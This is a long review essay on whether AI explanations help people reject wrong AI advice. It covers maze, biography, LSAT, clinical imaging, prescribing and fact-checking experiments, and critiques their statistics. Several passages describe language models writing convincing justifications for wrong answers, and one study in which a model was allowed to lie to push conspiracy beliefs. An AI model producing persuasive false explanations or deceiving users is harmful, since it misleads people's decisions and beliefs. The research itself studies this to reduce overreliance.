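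Even if people can verify an AI's answers perfectly, they still have to work out the ones it gets wrong. In another of their examples, an AI that classifies images is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves, so someone who is right 80% of the time alone improves to 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time improves to 55%.

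To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, including the mazes. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people did better when they saw the AI's advice and confidence scores without an explanation.

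Five out of five is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Some of those judgements could have gone the other way. For example, they counted written rationales as allowing verification for trivia questions but not for LSAT questions or questions about long documents. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, so someone could call an explanation verifiable after seeing it succeed. The classification also concerns complementary performance, which can improve without people accepting fewer of the AI's errors.

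Two abandoned experiments fit the theory poorly. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted its answer in the passage. Fok and Weld cite this kind of highlight as an explanation that lets people verify an answer. For example, a sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. But the effects did not look large, and Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped both experiments early and did not report the numbers.

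The researchers suspect the task was too easy. The harder version had five paragraphs instead of one, but many people said they had just skimmed or searched for the relevant words. If so, the highlight was easy to check but saved little work, which fits the cost-benefit account better than the idea that verification is enough by itself. Still, the researchers adopted the maze task after a more realistic one gave disappointing results, so the maze results show what an explanation can do in favourable conditions.

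### Easy and ambiguous biographies

The maze experiments seem to suggest that explanations help most when the task is hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) appear to have found the opposite. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, highlighted words seemed to reduce overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. (This is a different Zhang from the one who tested confidence scores.)

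In one experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified nine biographies on their own, then 19 with an AI's answer shown above the text. The AI got five of those 19 wrong. About half of the participants also saw highlights of the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer.

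The measure of difficulty was how much people agreed with each other in those first answers. About 96% gave the same answer for a woman who had begun her teaching career at an elementary school. The AI labelled her a professor. Only about 51% agreed on a woman who helped children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement. The AI labelled her a psychologist, but she was a teacher.

Converted from log-odds to percentages, the model's estimates of how often people chose the AI's wrong answer are:

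| Difficulty | Without the AI | Advice alone | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 52% | 74% | 77% |

Wrong AI advice misled people at every level of difficulty, even on biographies that almost everyone classified correctly alone. The highlights seem to have reduced this effect on easy biographies but not on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected the highlights to have no effect on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

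The evidence for this pattern is weak. A test of whether the effect of highlights changed with difficulty was significant (p = .039), but the difference between the two displays was not significant at any of the three difficulty levels. The same test on how often people found the right profession was not significant (p = .118). The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between biographies, and only three biographies were easy and three were hard, so one or two unusual biographies could have produced the result.

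The results for easy biographies are consistent with those for small mazes. Highlights had an estimated benefit of about 0.57 in log-odds on easy biographies, which is well inside the wide interval for small mazes. It is unclear why a drawn path helped so much in large mazes when highlights did not help with hard biographies.

The two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it has a single solution that a patient person can find, and a drawn path is still fairly easy to check. An ambiguous biography is hard because the text supports more than one answer, even though it takes no more work to read than a clear one. Knowing which words influenced the AI doesn't show which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people check highlights against what they already believe. Someone sure that the woman is a schoolteacher can see that the AI is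 wrong, but someone with no firm opinion has nothing to compare the highlights with.

| Task and explanation | Solving it alone | Checking the advice | Overreliance with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn path | Easy | Easy | No clear change |
| Large maze, drawn path | Hard | Fairly easy | Much lower |
| Large maze, written path | Hard | Hard | No clear change |
| Clear biography, highlights | Easy | Easy | Perhaps lower |
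| Ambiguous biography, highlights | Hard | Hard | No reduction |

Explanations can thus help most when the task is hard to solve but the explanation is easy to check. No experiment has varied both kinds of difficulty in the same task, so this is an interpretation of results from different tasks.

It may also be sensible to accept advice on an ambiguous biography. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could have expected at the time. If the AI is more likely to be right than the person, following its advice is a good decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The AI in this experiment was right on 89% of biographies in a standard test, far above people's accuracy on the hard ones. However, the participants did not know that figure, and a person whose job is to catch errors still has to catch plausible ones.

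### Written explanations for visual puzzles and LSAT questions

The written path through a maze suggests that an explanation's form can matter as much as its content. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' explanations for visual puzzles and LSAT questions. People who saw the explanations corrected few of the AI's errors on the puzzles but did unusually well on the LSAT questions.

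The puzzles show a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. In a first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's choice raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

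Cohen and colleagues then compared several displays, with 20 people in each group. Each person answered ten puzzles or ten LSAT questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer, much more than most such experiments pay.

| Task and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
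| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: advice alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The probabilities were the AI's estimates of how likely each option was to be right. On the puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 30 of the 80 wrong answers that the group received, while people who saw written explanations corrected 13. Written explanations did slightly better than advice alone on accuracy, which was 53.5%. The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more, which is a familiar pattern. They accepted more of the right advice but corrected no more of the wrong advice.

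Cohen and colleagues think written explanations fail on visual puzzles because readers have to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. The written path through a maze has the same drawback. LSAT questions are already in words, so a written explanation can lay out the steps of the argument for the reader to check.

But the comparison between written explanations and probabilities on the puzzles is confounded, because the two groups saw different sets of puzzles and advice from different AIs. The written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle. Claude's errors may simply have been harder to spot. People without any AI also got only 24.6% of the puzzles right, so participants would rarely have been able to correct wrong advice, however it was displayed.

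In the LSAT experiment, all four groups got advice from the same AI. The group that saw AI-written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Agreeing with the AI more often can't produce both changes. This group was more accurate than each of the other three (p < .001).

The explanations may have worked because they covered more than the recommended answer. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the argument, and they showed people its explanations unedited. If participants saw all of these, they could compare the options instead of judging the case for only one. This resembles the maze with a path drawn to every exit, which Fok and Weld predicted would help. On the visual puzzles, Claude was prompted to explain only the choice it thought best. The two tasks therefore differed in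 the AI, the prompt, the number of options and whether they used words or pictures, and any of these could explain the opposite results.

It is also unclear whether the LSAT explanations reduced overreliance, because people choosing among four options can correct more of the AI's errors without accepting fewer of them. The group that got advice without explanations accepted only 62.5% of the AI's right answers, so they were hardly deferring to it. The explanations may have helped people work out the right answer more than doubt the wrong one.

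The significance tests for error recovery are unreliable. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy on both tasks (50.55 for the puzzles and 22.30 for the LSAT questions). Two different measures would almost never give identical results on even one task, so the figures for one of them are probably copying mistakes. With 20 people per group and four AI errors each, the differences in recovery are best treated as suggestive.

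Probabilities helped on the puzzles because DCNet tended to spread them across several options when it was likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its top choice led by more than 10 percentage points and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone, although this calculation reuses the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. It would have been of little use on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong. The people who saw those probabilities had the lowest accuracy of the four groups.

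## Experiments with doctors and medical students

Some explanations made clinicians more accurate in experiments, but there is little sign that clinicians became better at rejecting wrong advice. These results only partly support the expectation that doctors are harder to mislead than members of the public with no training in the task, who were the participants in most of the experiments so far. Doctors should have an advantage because they can compare an explanation with what they already know, and they are used to decisions in which a mistake harms someone.

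### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank used for medical exams, which makes 3,855 decisions. A typical question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats, and asked which of five drugs he should take. (The paper calls these diagnostic decisions and the students physicians.)

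Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half the students also saw a written explanation that went through the patient's test results and argued for the recommended drug. The payment rule rewarded students for reporting their true beliefs, and the average student earned about $15. Better answers also increased a donation to patients with a fatal nerve disease.

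GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the questions in the whole bank correctly. The students had scored 61.7% on a short test without GPT-4o's help. In the table, accuracy is the average probability that students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
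| All questions | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 |

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reported smaller changes: +4.3 points when the AI's advice was right and −4.6 when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 73.4% of the time, those figures give a net gain of 1.9 points. That version reported a net gain of 3.2 points, which leaves out the loss on wrong advice. The newer figures do give a net gain of 3.3 points.

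Explanations did the most harm when a student's first choice was right and the AI then recommended a different drug. In those cases, the final share on the right drug was 35.7% after advice alone and 21.3% after advice with an explanation. When students started with the wrong drug and got right advice, explanations helped by about as much, raising the final share from 74.6% to 88.4%. The harmful case was fairly rare, since the reported averages imply that only about three in ten first choices were right on the questions the AI got wrong.

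### How much the students trusted the AI

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students thought the AI was. They calculated this from the change in each student's beliefs, without asking the students. The calculation used Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability after new evidence.

Suppose a student gives a drug probability p, and an AI with accuracy μ then recommends it. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student's new probability should be

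π = pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

A student who starts at 30% should move to about 83% if the AI is right 73.4% of the time. If the student moves to 93% instead, solving the formula for μ gives about 88%, which means the student has acted as if the AI were right that often.

| Average implied accuracy of the AI | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
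| When the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure is the 88.2% in the table minus a true accuracy of 73%, and it covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Students who saw no explanations already overestimated the AI by 10.9 points in those cases, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15.2 points. When the AI was wrong, explanations added about 3 points.

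Some of the excess may not be a mistake. If an explanation reminds a student of a fact about a drug and the student becomes more confident, the student has learned something, but the formula counts the added confidence as too much trust in the AI.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more when the AI was wrong. But students more often agreed with the AI beforehand when it was right, which left less room for their beliefs to move. In the table above, the gap between right and wrong advice is 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. With explanations, students trusted both right and wrong advice a little more, and told them apart about as well as they did without explanations.

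The proposed cause is that language models write equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the paper's model, and the experiment did not measure how convincing the explanations were.

### What the headline of harm leaves out

Explanations helped on the average question. They helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, which the paper presents as a paradox. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on balance with any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time.

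This is the familiar gain from agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. Students with explanations were still slightly less accurate than the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. With these figures, explanations make results worse overall if following wrong advice does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as ignoring correct advice.

The experiment also tested whether showing uncertainty protects people. Half of the students saw the AI's two most likely drugs with a probability for each, and the rest saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 without them, and Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. The final accuracies give a different impression:

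| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities did better than those who didn't, whether or not they saw an explanation. Explanations reduced their performance more because their performance without explanations was higher, and the difference between the two groups' reductions could easily be due to chance.

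The paper's estimate that explanations are worth $1.82 billion a year to the world's health systems is best ignored. Its inputs (500 million diagnoses, $11,000 per error and a gain of 3.3 percentage points) multiply to about $182 billion, and exam questions are a poor basis for either figure.

### Heatmaps that showed the AI looking at the wrong thing

In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a case very close to Fok and Weld's example of an AI that highlights an area outside the lung.

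The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They did two cases alone and six with an AI's ratings. Three of the six had ratings from a reasonably accurate AI, and the other three had ratings from an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased version rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

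A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the AI. For the biased AI, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones whose low density is a sign of old age.

| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 |
| Accurate AI with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 |

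The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI (95% interval for the difference −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. Unlike the written explanations for medical students, they showed no sign of making matters worse.

Most clinicians seem not to have acted on the evidence of bias shown on the screen. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the AI when they saw them. One possible reason they didn't is that two-thirds of participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A coloured patch over a bone shows which part of the image the AI used, but clinicians can infer from it that the AI is guessing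 the patient's age only if they know that AI systems take such shortcuts.

Even a clinician who works this out learns only to ignore the AI. Unlike a maze path that crosses a wall, the heatmap does not prove the AI's answer wrong, because an 80-year-old with breathing failure may well have pneumonia.

### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Each chose an antidepressant for 17 fictional patients, five without help and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The AI recommended a best choice in eight of the 12 cases and a poor one in the other four.

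The experiment included an empty explanation, the control that Eiband and colleagues had asked for. This was a statement that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. Every clinician saw it and three other displays: no explanation, four facts from the patient's history that had influenced the AI, and prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep.

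| Display | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without the AI. Wrong advice lowered this to 0.299 on average, while right advice raised it to only 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance.

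Jacobs and colleagues report that clinicians were significantly less accurate when they received wrong advice with facts from the patient's history than when they had no AI. To isolate the effect of the explanation, this accuracy (0.262) should be compared with accuracy after wrong advice with no explanation (0.298), and that difference is well within chance. The empty explanation had no detectable effect either, which is further evidence against the idea that any reason at all will persuade people. Clinicians given wrong advice were most accurate when the explanation gave prescribing rules, the only explanation here that they could use to check the drug against the patient, but that difference could be chance too.

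More notably, the clinicians made little use of the advice. They scored 0.356 both with and without the AI's help, while following it every time would have scored 0.667. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Picking at random among 24 drugs would match the AI about 4% of the time, so some of these participants may not have been reading closely. The researchers had recruited them through social media over two days. The right answers were also partly a matter of opinion, since they came from five specialists' ratings in one region of the country.

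### Clinicians compared with lay people

A 2026 experiment by researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested lay people and clinicians on diagnosing skin disease. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

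This comparison between lay people and clinicians is the most direct evidence that training protects people, but some of the difference may come from the tasks they did. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed the possible diagnoses for a skin condition.

If clinicians can already judge a prediction well, an explanation may add little. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

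### Clinical experiments in which explanations helped

Several recent experiments report benefits. In each, the explanation pointed to something that the clinician could look for in the image.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained an AI on explanations that dermatologists had written. For each skin image, the AI named the features that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole and marked their locations, so a dermatologist could check whether the features were there. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations.

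The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .013), but the explanations may not have caused it. Everyone assessed the same 16 images first with the plain AI and then with explanations, so a second look might have helped by itself. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* by randomising the order. Their 125 participants, including 50 radiologists, looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions: alone, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

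The trial appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), a summary by the physician Yusuf Yeşil, reports that correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading without AI. The figure therefore includes the benefit of the advice itself as well as any effect of the annotations, and it excludes cases in which the AI was wrong.

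Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because an AI that is right 80% of the time gives readers four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Annotations are well suited to reducing wrongful rejections, because a reader who doubts that there is a bleed can look at the marked spot and see it. Annotations can't show that the unmarked parts of a scan are clear, so a reader has to search all of it to catch a bleed the AI missed.

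The third experiment tested written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

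Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and on 15 with the bare diagnosis, so some of the gain came from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit from the steps when they used a statistical model to account for whether the AI was right (p = .016). They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed many of the cases where help mattered most.

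According to the abstract, explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but the acceptance rates do not support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare version. With the ranked list, they accepted the AI's wrong first choice 80% of the time. Giving reasons for several options had seemed to help people with LSAT questions, but it may have hurt here. However, the versions were wrong on different cases, and the ranked list's errors may have been easier to believe.

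In an experiment on chest X-rays, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. A radiologist can confirm that a shadow is where the AI reports it and still be misled about what the shadow means.

### What written cases can show about clinical practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases on a screen, which let researchers give clinicians wrong advice without harming anyone. A well-run experiment like this can show that an explanation changes clinicians' decisions about the case as written.

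These experiments can't show how often doctors would accept wrong AI advice on a ward. The AI was wrong or biased in half of the assisted cases in Jabbour's experiment, a third in the antidepressant experiment and a fifth in the head-scan trial. Doctors who use a tool that seldom fails may check it less. They may also learn its weaknesses over months of use, which they can't do in nine cases. Yesil points out that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could make both kinds of mistake worse.

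Doctors working from written cases also lack most of their usual ways of checking advice. Someone has already chosen which facts to include, and a doctor who doubts the AI can't re-examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. An explanation may matter more when it is the only thing they can check. But in practice, a busy doctor may skip the other checks if a fluent explanation makes them seem unnecessary.

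In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received safe or unsafe recommendations from an AI. They could look through each patient's data and examine a mannequin before an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour.

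## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In most experiments, these explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, however, links to sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

### Arguments for any answer

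In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers had to write the arguments for wrong LSAT answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to a question was correct, and it wrote a paragraph justifying that answer. Participants rated how well these explanations justified the answers, giving an average of 5.51 out of 7 when the answer was wrong and 5.52 when it was right.

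Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the same ability on a larger scale. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Average belief moved substantially in whichever direction the model argued. The truth had some advantage, since arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for one. However, people may respond differently to a short explanation beside a recommendation than to a conversation about a disputed belief.

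An explanation written by a language model also may not describe how the model reached its answer. The explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could not have done so, because the researchers chose the answer first and asked for reasons afterwards. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought at least some of ChatGPT's explanations described how it had reached its answers.

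If explanations described the model's reasoning, they should help people predict what it will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

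### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

An early experiment on fact-checking found a large difference between the effects of right and wrong explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Half the claims were true, and other people had written all of them from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. For each claim, the researchers gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) ten Wikipedia passages and asked it to explain whether the claim was true. It was right on 78% of the claims.

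There were five groups of 16 people:

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw only ChatGPT's verdict and explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. Some said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Reading an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for reading the passages.

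No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so some of the harm may have come from the wrong advice itself.

Arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's errors, but people also lost much of the benefit when it was right. The standard score from signal detection theory measures how well people told ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, if choosing the same answer as ChatGPT counts as accepting it. They scored 0.74 with one-sided explanations, 0.76 with two-sided ones and 0.91 with the passages. So two-sided explanations made people more sceptical than one-sided ones did, but not noticeably better at telling right from wrong.

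Seeing arguments for and against a claim may not be enough to help readers judge it. One claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and its argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball can't tell which of these confident statements is right.

### Plain and persuasive rationales

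*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) included the prediction-only condition that the fact-checking experiment lacked, and varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be.

Half of the 320 participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o correctly predicted about three-quarters of the incomes and two-thirds of the course results. On each task, 40 people saw only its prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, but the extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated and sometimes manipulative language. Each participant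 made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Marusich and colleagues had registered three predictions:

- Accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between the displays (p = .44).
- People would follow the AI more as explanations became more persuasive. The displays did differ (p = .03), but the neutral explanation was the only one that raised reliance significantly above the prediction-only condition. The persuasive version fell just short, and with the extreme version the effect tapered off.
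- Confidence would match accuracy less well with persuasive explanations. They found no evidence of this.

So explanations in plain prose were enough to make people follow the AI more, and versions written to be more persuasive did not increase this further. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the extreme versions unconvincing. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Alufaisan and colleagues found no such rise in reliance when the explanation was a short rule, although their experiment could have missed a small one.

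The registered tests did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, but Marusich and colleagues did so in a later exploratory analysis. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions by as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups by more. People also took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. The share of people more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, but these differences were not significant.

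The researchers suggest that accuracy stayed level because explanations made people less discerning. That is possible, but the data are also consistent with no change in discernment. When an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting both its right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often raises accuracy by only 2 points, and an experiment with 80 people per display could easily miss a gain that small.

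### Longer explanations and fuller displays

Longer explanations also make answers seem more reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Participants could not answer most of the questions themselves, so they had to judge from the explanation. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better.

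Changing the wording of explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and these probabilities, which users don't normally see, carry some information about whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues used explanations that opened with doubtful language when the probability was low and confident language when it was high. They measured what people believed about the answers, which may differ from whether people would act on them.

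The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested how more detailed displays affected people's decisions. The most detailed display added explanations and separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data. With it, people accepted right advice more often (x rose from 67.8% to 77.4%) but corrected wrong advice less often (y fell from 43.8% to 35.4%). The researchers used a slope to judge whether people had become better at telling right advice from wrong or were only more inclined to accept advice.

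On a graph with x along the bottom and y up the side, the line from the plainest display to the fullest has a slope of

(35.4 − 43.8) / (77.4 − 67.8) = −8.4 / 9.6 ≈ −0.88

Mishra and colleagues compared this with two benchmarks. A uniform rise in acceptance gives a slope of −1. Accuracy is 0.75x + 0.25y here, because the AI was right on 75% of the cars, so it stays constant when

0.75 × (change in x) + 0.25 × (change in y) = 0

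People saw three pieces of right advice for every wrong one. Their overall accuracy would therefore have stayed the same if it had fallen three times as much when the advice was wrong as it rose when the advice was right, which is a slope of −3. The observed slope was close to −1, so the fall was about as large as the rise. Overall accuracy went up, but nearly all of the change looks like people agreeing more with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

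The second benchmark, the slope at which accuracy stays constant, depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability p, the slope is −p/(1 − p), which is −19 when p is 95%. In that case, people's accuracy would not fall even if a display reduced their correction of the AI's errors by up to 19 percentage points for each extra point of right advice they accepted.

The slope of −0.88 is imprecise because participants saw so few wrong recommendations. By a rough calculation, the true change in corrections could range from a fall of 17 points to almost no change, which would put the slope between about −1.8 and 0. A modest gain in discrimination is therefore still possible.

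The separate verdicts did more harm than the explanations. Comparing all the people who saw them with all those who didn't, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, and correction of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. They came from the cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
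|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice corrected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: wrong advice corrected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People seem to have treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation. But agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

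### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources in the same experiment. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI assistant called Theta gave them an answer to each question, and half of its answers were correct. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity found the links.

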